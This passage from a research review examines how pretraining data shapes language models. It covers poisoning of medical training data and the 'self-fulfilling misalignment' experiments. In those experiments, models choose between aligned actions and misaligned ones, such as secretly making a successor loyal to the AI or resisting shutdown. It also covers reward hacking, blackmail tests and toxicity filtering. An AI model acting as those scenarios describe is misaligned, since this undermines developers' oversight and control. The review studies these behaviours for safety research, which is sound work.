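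The medical centre NYU Langone reports that, in a study by its researchers, corrupting as little as 0.001% of a model's training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at that level of corruption, but it gives no rate for a model trained on unaltered data, so its figure doesn't show how much the misinformation increased errors. The most popular open-source benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the corrupted models. In a simulation, checking the models' output against a database of established biomedical relationships caught 91.9% of the malicious content.

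These results support deleting medical misinformation, but they undermine the usual evidence that false content doesn't affect capability. The corrupted models gave worse medical answers, and the benchmarks didn't detect this loss of capability. A developer who removes false medical text might likewise see no change in the scores, whether or not the model has improved.

The harm on unrelated medical subjects resembles emergent misalignment, but it could also mean that the models simply learned less accurate medical information. Testing which claims the models internally represented as true could help distinguish the two explanations.

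### Keeping false claims and marking them as false

In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose fine-tuning models on false claims that are labelled as false and paired with corrections, instead of filtering false claims out. These examples would make up 5–10% of the fine-tuning text. They argue that models learn the style of misinformation as well as its content, including phrases such as "some experts believe" and citations of studies that don't exist, and that deleting particular claims leaves that style in the data and doesn't train the model to reject misinformation.

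Researchers trained four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on 1,611 claims from fact-checkers mixed with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the share of 200 new false claims that the models rejected rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. MMLU scores fell by half a point. The benefit partly carried over to new subjects. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political ones.

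Larger doses added little benefit. Raising the dose from 5% to 20% in Mistral-7B increased rejection from 79.0% to 85.0% but reduced the MMLU score from 57.9% to 55.2%, compared with 58.4% for the original model.

The experiment has two serious gaps. Raza and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with the original models rather than with models fine-tuned on the ordinary questions alone, so some of the gain may not come from the false claims. They also do not report how often the models rejected true claims, and a model that rejected everything would score 100% on the test. They acknowledge that a model might refuse legitimate questions that resemble misinformation, and that no collection of false claims can keep up with new ones.

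Labels alone may not protect a model either. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each training document saying that the document was meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed the false parts. Both notices weakened the models' belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When asked, the models could easily tell from the notice that the documents were false.

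The likely reason is that the rest of the document still asserted the claim, and training rewarded the model for predicting those assertions. In Raza and colleagues' examples, the model instead learns to produce a correction. Slocum and colleagues also prevented false beliefs without corrections. They trained the model on conversations whose instructions said the claims were false and told the model to pretend they were true. When the instructions were absent, the trained model no longer expressed the belief. This method resembles inoculation prompting. The instruction to pretend prevented belief completely in conversations but was less effective in ordinary documents.

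### Learning to recognise falsehood

Theoretical work suggests that a model needs some exposure to false statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) studied a very small language model trained on text in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. In such text, whether earlier statements were true helps predict what comes next. For example, a claim that follows "Paris is in Germany" is more likely to be false. The small model first memorised individual facts. Much later in training, it developed an internal representation that separated true statements from false ones, and its predictions improved. The researchers found supporting evidence in full-sized pretrained models.

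If all the training text were true, this distinction would not help prediction, and a model might never learn it. This is an inference from the proposed mechanism, not a result from removing false statements from a real pretraining dataset. The same reasoning implies that false statements help a model learn the distinction most when they cluster in unreliable documents, and much less when scattered through otherwise accurate ones.

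A model that represents truth isn't necessarily honest, since lying also requires knowing what is true. Raza and colleagues measured factual accuracy and the rejection of false claims, so their results don't show that labelled falsehoods improve honesty. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models with labelled falsehoods, with only the corrections, and with neither, then using Ren and colleagues' method to compare how often each model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The closest evidence on unlabelled falsehoods comes from *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which found that fine-tuning on wrong mathematics raised deception scores. However, those training examples showed an assistant giving wrong answers, so they may have taught bad conduct as well as false facts.

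## Writing about AI and how models expect an AI to behave

The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that a model will behave as AIs behave in its training text, because developers later tell it that it is an AI too. Learning the wrong capital of France teaches a model nothing about how an assistant should act, but a film script in which a ship's computer kills the crew might. If the hypothesis is right and most training text about AIs depicts treacherous machines, removing that text should make the model more trustworthy.

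The best-known case for the idea is *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) by Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout. He argued that training a powerful model to predict a blog post about models with bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals, and he urged developers to test this. Tice and colleagues also credit earlier essays by Janus (2022) and Joe Carlsmith (2024).

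The argument begins with pretraining, when a model learns to predict how many kinds of characters behave, including AIs. The model can also apply a general statement from its training text even when nobody repeats it. A model trained on many statements that AIs resist shutdown could therefore resist shutdown itself. Post-training then casts the model as an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues call the starting point for post-training the alignment prior, meaning the range of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when told to play a particular character. This corresponds to the weights p(c) in the earlier formula for emergent misalignment, once the prompt has established that the character is an AI.

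Stories about AI can show up in a model's answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which a commenter quoted under TurnTrout's post, describes an early version that sometimes treated fictional scenarios from the company's safety research as fact. That version mentioned Jones Foods, an invented chicken producer that had supposedly helped to train it. The model had learned details from the stories, but this doesn't show that it had adopted the motives of the AIs in them. Turner, who wrote the post, called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

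### Objections from before the experiments

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to critics who feared that the group's scenario *AI 2027*, in which AIs turn against their developers, might help cause what it describes. The group thinks post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. It gives the example of Claude, which doesn't act like the Terminator and seems to share its developer's interest in animal rights, although most people who write on the internet care less about it.

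The group also discusses a 2025 experiment at Anthropic. Hu and colleagues trained one version of Claude on invented documents saying that Claude habitually reward hacks, and another on documents saying it never cheats. The first version cheated more on a difficult task. But every kind of further training that addressed the model's behaviour removed most of the cheating. The researchers also added the documents in a separate round of fine-tuning, which probably gave the documents more influence than they would have had among billions of web pages.

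Another objection is that a model could learn the same motives from writing about people, and nobody could delete every story in which someone wants to live. Turner had cited an analysis that traced a model's wish to keep running to a script about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Bronson Schoen commented that the second most influential text was about a man dying of thirst who encounters a snake.

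Another commenter, Raemon, expected highly capable AIs to work out deception for themselves, even if their training data left it out. Turner replied that he was worried that repeated descriptions of deceptive AIs strengthen a model's tendency to deceive, and that he wasn't trying to keep deception secret from the model. He compared this to training on more mathematics, which makes a model more mathematical without hiding the existence of computer code.

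### The pretraining experiment

In January 2026, Tice and colleagues published the first controlled test of the hypothesis in pretraining. They compared four of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained the first on ordinary data and the second on data with most writing about AI removed. For the third, they added synthetic documents about AIs that behave badly to the ordinary data, and for the fourth, they added synthetic documents about AIs that behave well.

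The misalignment test consists of 4,174 two-option scenarios that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned action usually offers something useful for almost any goal, such as more resources or protection from shutdown.

Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts, and the other 1,503 came from a textbook. The researchers wrote synthetic documents only for the first group, so the textbook scenarios test whether the effect spreads. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action when told that it was an AI.

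| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The right answers are easy to identify. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The test therefore measures what a small model expects an AI to do, and can't show whether a capable model would resist a real temptation.

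Ignorance alone doesn't explain the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models, because a model that no longer understood the questions would have moved towards 50%. But part of the gap may come from the unfiltered model's tendency to prefer an option because of its position in the list, which was the strongest of any model. The researchers asked every question in both orders and averaged the results, which pulls the score of a model with this bias towards 50%. They describe the bias as small, so it probably accounts for only some of the difference.

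The same deletion seemed to worsen results on a personality test, where the filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model's answers moved closer to chance because it lacked a good representation of how an AI should behave. Post-training removed most of the personality differences between the models.

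### When the documents arrive

The table shows only a small effect from the added misaligned documents, but the effect depended heavily on when the model saw them. Adding them only during midtraining, still at about 1% of the text, raised misalignment to 67% on the article questions and 60% on the textbook questions. Adding them in a final billion tokens of training, half of which were synthetic, raised it to 74% and 68%. These results are better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment than the six-point rise in the main experiment, because the effect clearly extended to questions that the documents didn't cover.

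They are also hard to reconcile with the main experiment. The model given misaligned documents throughout training had received about ten times as many by the end as the models given them only late, yet it was less misaligned. Its misalignment fell sharply at the start of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation.

The aligned documents worked well at any stage of training. Adding them only in the final billion tokens lowered misalignment on both question sets to 1% or less. The drop on the textbook questions means that the model had not just memorised answers. Still, those questions had the same format and author as the article questions and covered similar risks, so they did not test whether the effect extends to very different questions.

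Fiction about good AIs worked much less well than the documents written for the test scenarios. In one trial, the researchers rewrote classic novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to give the hero a loyal AI companion. In another, they used 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified only by an invented token. They suggest that the fiction did worse because novels spend most of their words on plot and scenery, or because the main documents worked mostly by resembling the test questions. If the second explanation is right, the fall from 45% to 9% greatly overstates how much aligned documents would improve behaviour in general.

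### What the filter removed

The filter deleted any page that mentioned an AI company, an AI safety organisation, a common technical term or a fictional villain such as Skynet. It also deleted pages that contained both a word such as "robot" and a word such as "kills" or "dangerous", even if the two had nothing to do with each other. Many of the terms that triggered it most often were technical, including "machine learning" and "transformers". It would also have deleted pages about electrical transformers.

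Tice and colleagues made the list broad on purpose. They labelled 529 documents by hand, 230 of which showed AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people, and designed the list to catch all 230 while removing less than a tenth of the data. The deleted pages included a report on a public discussion of military ethics, which mentioned a robot that finds land mines, and a podcast transcript with a long advertisement for a course on networking.

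Removing hostile portrayals, neutral technical writing and favourable descriptions of AI separately would help show which deletion lowered misalignment. The experiment also did not include a model trained with a random 9.3% of its data removed, though random deletion would probably not cause a 14-point change. The unfiltered model was built on a pretrained model from EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project, so small differences in training may have contributed to the change.

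Filtering adds little once the aligned documents are in the training data. When these documents were included throughout training, the base model trained on filtered data chose the misaligned action 4% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the one trained on unfiltered data. After post-training, the filtered model did slightly better under three system prompts and slightly worse with no system prompt. Tice and colleagues conclude that filtering wasn't worth the effort or the risk of losing useful text.

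### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training. The next table shows the share of misaligned choices on the article questions before and after post-training. The system prompt for the second column of figures described the model only as an AI assistant. The prompt for the third column also described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Base model | After: "AI assistant" | After: "helpful, honest and harmless" |
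|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Writing about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

For these assistants, deletion still reduced measured misalignment, as the claim predicts. Across the four system prompts, the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one by 4 to 10 points on the article questions and by 5 to 13 on the textbook questions. But the model that had seen misaligned documents throughout training did better than the filtered model on both sets of questions under every prompt.

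Tice and colleagues suggest that training on examples of bad behaviour early makes the behaviour easier for post-training to target, and they cite a similar result for toxic text. But the model trained on the misaligned documents only in midtraining ended up more misaligned than the unfiltered model, so exposure alone isn't enough. The amount or timing must matter too, unless the surprising result came from chance differences between single runs.

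Post-training also improved the other models surprisingly little. With the plain "AI assistant" prompt, the unfiltered model improved by less than four points and the filtered one not at all. The researchers point out that their safety examples were mostly about toxic content and requests for dangerous help, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. They also left out reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore can't show whether the differences would remain after the more targeted training that commercial developers use.

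Ordinary training can produce similar scores without any of these documents. OLMo 3, an open model of about the same size, chose the misaligned action 13.6% of the time with the "AI assistant" prompt, close to the 12.4% for the model trained on aligned documents. OLMo 3 is also much more capable, averaging 0.66 on the benchmarks Tice and colleagues used, compared with 0.49 for their unfiltered model. Some of what the test measures may improve with better training.

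The differences persisted after further training on harmless tasks. After the models trained on another 1.86 million conversations containing Python code and multiple-choice questions, their misalignment rates stayed close to their levels after post-training.

### The cost in capability

The filtered model averaged 0.48 across seven benchmarks, and the unfiltered one averaged 0.49. The largest drop, from 0.33 to 0.28, was on a test of how well models handle the individual letters in words. That skill has no obvious connection to AI, so the drop may be noise.

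None of the seven benchmarks was designed to measure what a model knows about AI, where a loss would be most likely. A filter that removes pages about machine learning should make a model worse at explaining it, and could make the model less useful for safety research. In the discussion of TurnTrout's post, Raemon wanted to use slightly superhuman AIs to align more powerful ones, and didn't see how the weaker AIs could do this without studying how alignment fails.

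A model trained on little writing about AI may also be worse at judging its own conduct. The filter removes much of what people have written about whether an AI should cheat on a test or copy itself to another server. A filtered model might think of cheating less often, but handle it worse if reinforcement learning led it to cheat anyway. Nobody has tested this on the filtered model.

Adding aligned documents seems to have lowered capability more than deletion did. The average score fell to 0.45 when they were present throughout training, and to 0.47 when they were added late. Most of the larger drop came from two reasoning tests, where scores fell from 0.85 to 0.74 and from 0.66 to 0.55. The model trained with misaligned documents throughout had a similar drop on the second test, which suggests that the moral content of the documents was not the cause. On filtered data, adding aligned documents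 throughout left both reasoning scores almost unchanged but cut the mathematics score from 0.35 to 0.24. Differences this erratic would be expected if single runs vary a good deal, and Tice and colleagues think changes in the order of the training data may have contributed.

### Larger models and more realistic tests

The most direct follow-up is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of o4-mini, on 230,000 of Tice's aligned documents (about 340 million tokens) and a second copy on the same number of misaligned documents. They left a third copy unchanged. All three then learned to reason through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar problems. None had safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

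On Tice's own questions, the copy trained on aligned documents did best and the copy trained on misaligned ones did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models were much better aligned. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold in ordinary conversation. OpenAI ran seven tests covering compliance with its published rules for model behaviour, deception in real ChatGPT conversations, blackmail and other misconduct. The copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five. The copy trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, while the other did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well on every test as the copy trained without extra documents.

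In the third group of tests, the models acted as agents, for example on programming problems they could pass only by cheating. Averaged over these tests, the three copies didn't differ significantly. The aligned documents gave the best result on two of the tests and the worst on another.

The researchers suspect that reading about alignment in any form makes the subject more prominent for a model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. Tice and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their own odd result. The documents may also have made the models better at recognising tests, which the researchers suggest checking in future work.

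OpenAI added documents rather than removing them, so its result doesn't directly contradict the benefit that Tice and colleagues found from filtering, but it does make a large benefit in real use less likely. If training on hundreds of millions of tokens about treacherous AIs just before post-training doesn't make a model behave worse as an agent, removing scattered mentions from web data may not make it behave much better. This inference is uncertain because web text affects a model throughout pretraining, and the researchers think the effects of earlier changes to the data might last longer.

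There is some evidence that earlier changes have broader effects. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of their pretraining documents. They then tested models of up to 3 billion parameters on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Inserting reflections throughout pretraining led to fewer risky choices, while inserting the same reflections only in midtraining did not. The gap between early and late insertion was about 4 points for a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion.

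Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of the benefit from documents added at the end, perhaps because the tests differed. Late documents could be enough to change answers to questions that closely resemble them, as they did in OpenAI's experiment, while values that carry over to unfamiliar situations might need to be present from the start. The kind of document probably matters too, since Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, substantially reduced agents' misconduct by midtraining on documents about the principles a model should follow.

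These experiments don't cover models that think of themselves as superhuman AIs, the case that worries some researchers most. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has noted that the problem may become far worse in such models, because pretraining text seems to portray superhuman AIs much more negatively than ordinary assistants.

### Expectations and emergent misalignment

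If emergent misalignment works by strengthening a bad character the model has already learned, a model that has learned to predict good behavior from AIs should resist it better. Tice and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their four main models on the bad medical, financial and sporting advice that Edward Turner and colleagues created. All four became broadly misaligned after training on each dataset, and no version of the pretraining data gave consistent protection. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model whose training data included millions of documents about well-behaved AIs recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

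*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar result for two models pretrained on aligned documents and one unfiltered model. The pretraining data made almost no difference, and all three gave misaligned answers 6.6–7.3% of the time after harmful fine-tuning. A strong inoculation prompt during the fine-tuning lowered this to 0.2–0.3% in each model.

A toy experiment by Askin and colleagues suggests that the effect of removing misaligned examples may depend on how hard the task is. They pretrained small models on artificial tasks that each had an aligned and a misaligned version, and varied the share of misaligned examples from 32.5% to 100%. The share hardly affected how widely misalignment spread after narrow fine-tuning on an easy task, but on a hard task the spread seemed to depend on exposure to the misaligned version in pretraining. Removing such examples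 might therefore help with misaligned behavior that is hard to learn, though these tasks are very different from natural language.

Experiments on reward hacking conflict over whether a model's beliefs about AI protect it from misalignment. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which pretraining-style documents eliminated the broad misalignment caused by reward hacking by breaking the link between reward hacking and bad character. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also used synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model held this belief even in debate and under hostile prompts, and it judged its own cheating more favourably. But the belief did not protect it from emergent misalignment when it learned to cheat. Inoculation prompts that presented cheating as acceptable did, keeping misalignment close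 to the level of models that had never cheated.

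## Toxic text in pretraining

Experiments show that base models trained on less toxic text produce less of it, as developers assumed when they began filtering. After post-training, however, a model trained on a good deal of toxic text can produce less of it than a model trained on almost none.

### What filtering does to a base model

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 filtered with varying strictness. They started from a copy of C4 without its usual word filter and scored each page with Perspective, a classifier that rates how likely a text is to be toxic, from 0 to 1. They then removed every page above a chosen score. In one run, they instead removed the least toxic pages.

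The table compares each model with one trained on all the pages. Toxic output is how often the model continued provocative prompts with text that Perspective rated as toxic. For the other two tests, the researchers first fine-tuned each model on the task.

| Pages removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Detecting toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
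| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, but the model became worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in all seven subject groups tested. Most of the loss in recognition came from hate speech designed to be hard for classifiers. On one such test set, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6.

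Toxicity filtering probably lowers performance partly because toxic pages often contain useful text. In the Pile, books had the most profanity of any source, but they also scored highly for quality. Removing books, 7% of the data, lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%, as much as the strictest toxicity filter did on C4. Removing academic text, 13% of the data, made almost no difference.

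Longpre and colleagues warn that question-answering may have suffered only because the filtered models were trained on less data. Their reverse filter, which removed the least toxic 8% of pages, is some evidence against this, because it improved question-answering while removing the most toxic 5% or 14% made it worse. But they trained each model only once, so differences of one or two percent could be noise.

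*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reports contrary evidence from a much smaller experiment with a better control. The researchers trained small models on about 100 million words, including speech to children, subtitles and Wikipedia. Deleting every toxic or hateful sentence, about 3.4% of the total, clearly reduced the models' preference for stereotypes and slightly lowered their scores for grammar and basic knowledge. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered the scores just as much but didn't reduce bias as much. The toxic sentences therefore seem to have contributed no more to the models' abilities than harmless ones. However, with so little training text, removing any of it may lower scores, and stereotyping is only one narrow kind of bad behaviour.

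Based on their results, Longpre and colleagues suggested that pretraining should prioritise teaching a model to recognise toxicity, because developers already had ways to reduce toxic output afterwards. They didn't test whether a model that recognises toxicity better is also easier to make civil.

### Why a rare concept may be hard to suppress

Li and colleagues tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Their argument starts from the observation that many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of a model's internal activations. Moving the activations along one of these directions makes the concept more or less prominent. But a model learns far more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some of them overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

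If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for another concept, such as politics, pushing the model away from toxicity also affects what it writes about politics. Rare concepts are likely to overlap more than common ones, because the resulting errors seldom come up in training and separating the directions would do little to improve the model. Li and colleagues suspected that filtering makes toxicity rare enough for this to happen.

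They measure a concept's overlap by its entanglement, which is its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other concept:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j other than i

Here v(i) is the direction of concept i, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another. The measure ignores the sign because two concepts with exactly opposite directions also cannot be moved separately.

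Some entanglement is unavoidable. When N directions share M dimensions, and N is larger than M, the squared similarity between pairs of directions averages at least (N − M) / ((N − 1)M). The largest value can't be below the average, so

largest entanglement ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

With 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, this is √(8/44), or about 0.43. At least two of the 12 directions must overlap by at least that much, however well a model arranges them.

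Li and colleagues trained tiny models of exactly this size on sequences from three artificial sources, one of which they made rarer than the others. Each source produced four distinct sequences. Sequences from the common sources had an average entanglement of about 0.8, well above the minimum. Sequences from the rare source were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards that level as the researchers added more of them to the training data.

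### Adding 4chan to the training data

The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open model design with about 1 billion parameters. The researchers mixed C4, which served as the clean text, with posts from 4chan's politics board. They trained two models on each mixture, with 4chan text making up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. Each run took less than 12 hours on 16 H100 chips, about a hundredth of the computing that Tice and colleagues needed for each of their models.

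The toxic text did no obvious harm to the models' abilities. Across eight benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, the average score was 0.51 or 0.52 for every mixture. The models also became steadily better at telling toxic statements from harmless ones, which agrees with Longpre and colleagues' results.

To see whether the models also represented toxicity more clearly internally, the researchers trained a probe on each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one word to another. Each probe classified texts as toxic or non-toxic from its head's activations. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text than with none, but more heads reached high accuracy. The number of high-accuracy heads matters because the main method for reducing toxicity changes only the heads whose probes are most accurate.

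That method is steering, which shifts a model's activations while it writes and leaves its weights alone. The researchers chose 30 heads and changed the activation h of each one at every step:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is a direction that leads away from toxicity, and α sets the steering strength. Weak, medium and strong steering used α values of 4, 8 and 12. Stronger steering should remove more toxicity but also disturb more of what the model has learned.

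They compared steering with five other methods, including a prompt asking for respectful language, fine-tuning on general instructions, and preference training.

The table compares the models trained on clean data with those trained on 10% 4chan text. The toxicity scores on ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) run from 0 to 100. ToxiGen contains statements about 13 minority groups, and RTP contains unfinished sentences from the web that tend to prompt toxic continuations. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

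| Method | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RTP | Clean: loss | 10% toxic: ToxiGen | 10% toxic: RTP | 10% toxic: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
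| Fine-tuning | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model on both tests, but it was less toxic whenever both models received the same treatment. A developer who compared only the base models would therefore have chosen the one that was more toxic once treated.

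### Comparing models at equal loss

Comparing the models at the same steering strength overstates the advantage of the one trained on 4chan, because steering damages that model more. Strong steering raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's loss rose from 2.60 to 2.88. Comparing versions with similar loss is fairer.

With medium steering, the model trained on 4chan had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. It scored much better on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). With weak steering, the 4chan model scored 16.25 on ToxiGen, against 28.31 for the clean model with medium steering, but their RealToxicityPrompts scores were almost identical (20.09 and 20.41). The 4chan model had the lower loss here, 2.65 against 2.72, so it probably kept a small advantage.

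The difference may be due to ToxiGen's focus on abuse of minorities, which is common on 4chan's politics board. The probes also learned to recognise toxicity from ToxiGen's statements. Training on 4chan may therefore have improved the model's grasp of this kind of toxicity much more than its grasp of toxicity in general.

Preference training gives stronger evidence for Li and colleagues' claim. The losses were nearly equal, and the model trained on 4chan was much less toxic on both tests. Even 5% 4chan text in the pretraining data lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score after preference training from 29.67 to 19.85. After ordinary fine-tuning, however, the advantage was only about two points on each test.

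Preference training barely changed the clean model, which suggests that it was a weak method for this purpose. The training used UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset that doesn't target toxicity. Training aimed directly at abuse might have made the clean model civil too and narrowed the gap between the models, but no run tested this.

The steering results also support the proposed explanation less than they seem to. If toxicity overlapped less with other concepts in the model trained on 4chan, steering against it should have damaged the rest of that model less, but medium and strong steering did more damage. The comparison may be unfair, because the same value of α may have shifted the activations further in one model than in the other. Li and colleagues also measured entanglement only in their tiny models. In Olmo-1B they measured probe accuracy, which showed that toxicity had become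 easier to detect in the activations, but not that its direction had become less entangled.

### Whether toxicity itself made the difference

The models given 4chan posts also trained on more text in total. This matters less for general ability, because Li and colleagues compared models at an equal number of training tokens. Accuracy on MMLU was 31.2% with no toxic text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. They report no equal-token comparison for toxicity after steering or preference training.

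Longer training alone seems unlikely to produce a gap as large as the one after preference training. A more plausible alternative is that any large collection of forum posts would have helped. Posts on 4chan are informal and argumentative, unlike much of C4, and a model trained with polite arguments from another forum might also have become easier to steer. Comparison with a model trained with the same amount of harmless forum text would show how much of the benefit comes from the abuse.

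Adding more toxic text didn't always make the model less toxic. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then increased again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. After preference training, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15% and the RealToxicityPrompts score at 10%. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right amount for their own models.

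They also added toxic text to a filtered dataset, whereas a developer usually has to decide whether to filter an unfiltered one. In Longpre and colleagues' copy of C4, about 5% of the data came from pages that scored above 0.9 for toxicity. That may be enough for a model to form a clear concept of abuse. If so, keeping those pages could bring most of the benefit, and adding 4chan text would mainly make the base model worse.

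The effect of scale is hard to predict. A larger model has more dimensions, which reduces the unavoidable overlap between concepts. For example, doubling the dimensions from 4 to 8 lowers the minimum overlap between 12 concepts from 0.43 to 0.21. A larger model could therefore represent toxicity clearly after seeing much less of it. But it also learns more concepts, and nobody knows how many. As of late 2026, no one seems to have repeated the experiment on a much larger model.

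### Related experiments

In the closest follow-up, *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used models of about the same size. They made six copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters and trained each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, about 1% of the amount the model had already been trained on. One kind was ordinary web text. Another described harmful situations, gave unsafe draft responses and then criticised or revised them. All six copies then went through identical fine-tuning and preference training.

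After fine-tuning, the copies behaved almost identically, and the one trained on criticised harm refused no more harmful requests than the one trained on web text. Preference training on UltraFeedback then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on web text and by 24.0 points in the copy trained on criticised harm. The researchers found a similar gap when they used reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task instead, and when they repeated the preference training with a model from another family.

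These results support judging pretraining data by the final model, because tests after fine-tuning would have missed the difference. They are weaker evidence about raw abuse, because the useful text contained both harm and criticism of it, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Text that only discussed how an AI ought to behave gave little or no protection. The protection also depended on training on the harmful scenarios last, and it almost disappeared when Lu and colleagues started from a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. A commercial developer would probably need far more than 500 million tokens to see any effect.

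Filtering had more favourable results in *IF-GUIDE* (2025), in which Coalson, Bae and colleagues trained models with up to 1 billion parameters from scratch. They replaced toxic documents with clean ones to keep the amount of text the same. They then had each model continue each prompt 25 times and recorded the toxicity of the worst continuation on a scale from 0 to 1. For their largest Pythia model, filtering lowered the average score from 0.585 to 0.375, while preference training on an unfiltered model lowered it only to 0.437. The filtered model was slightly better at predicting ordinary web text, but its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.9% to 49.1%.

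This result matches Li and colleagues' finding that filtering makes a base model less toxic. It doesn't test their main claim, because Coalson and colleagues never gave the filtered model preference training. Coalson and colleagues also used the same classifier to filter the data and to measure toxicity, which biases the test in favour of filtering.

Coalson and colleagues got a much larger reduction by keeping the toxic text and training against it. Ordinary training raises the probability of every word in the data, but their method lowered the probability of the words that contributed most to toxic output, up to 2% of the total. Toxicity in the same Pythia model fell to 0.118, though the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Adding preference training lowered toxicity to 0.097. They also found a direction in the model's activations that appeared to suppress toxicity,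 since pushing against it made the output extremely toxic. This fits the idea that a model can avoid abuse more reliably once it has learned what abuse is.

Image generators show no comparable benefit from harmful data. *No Safe Dose* reports that generators produced more unsafe pictures as the share of unsafe training images rose. They still produced some when that share was zero, because a generator can combine parts of harmless images into something unsafe.

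### From toxicity to other kinds of harm

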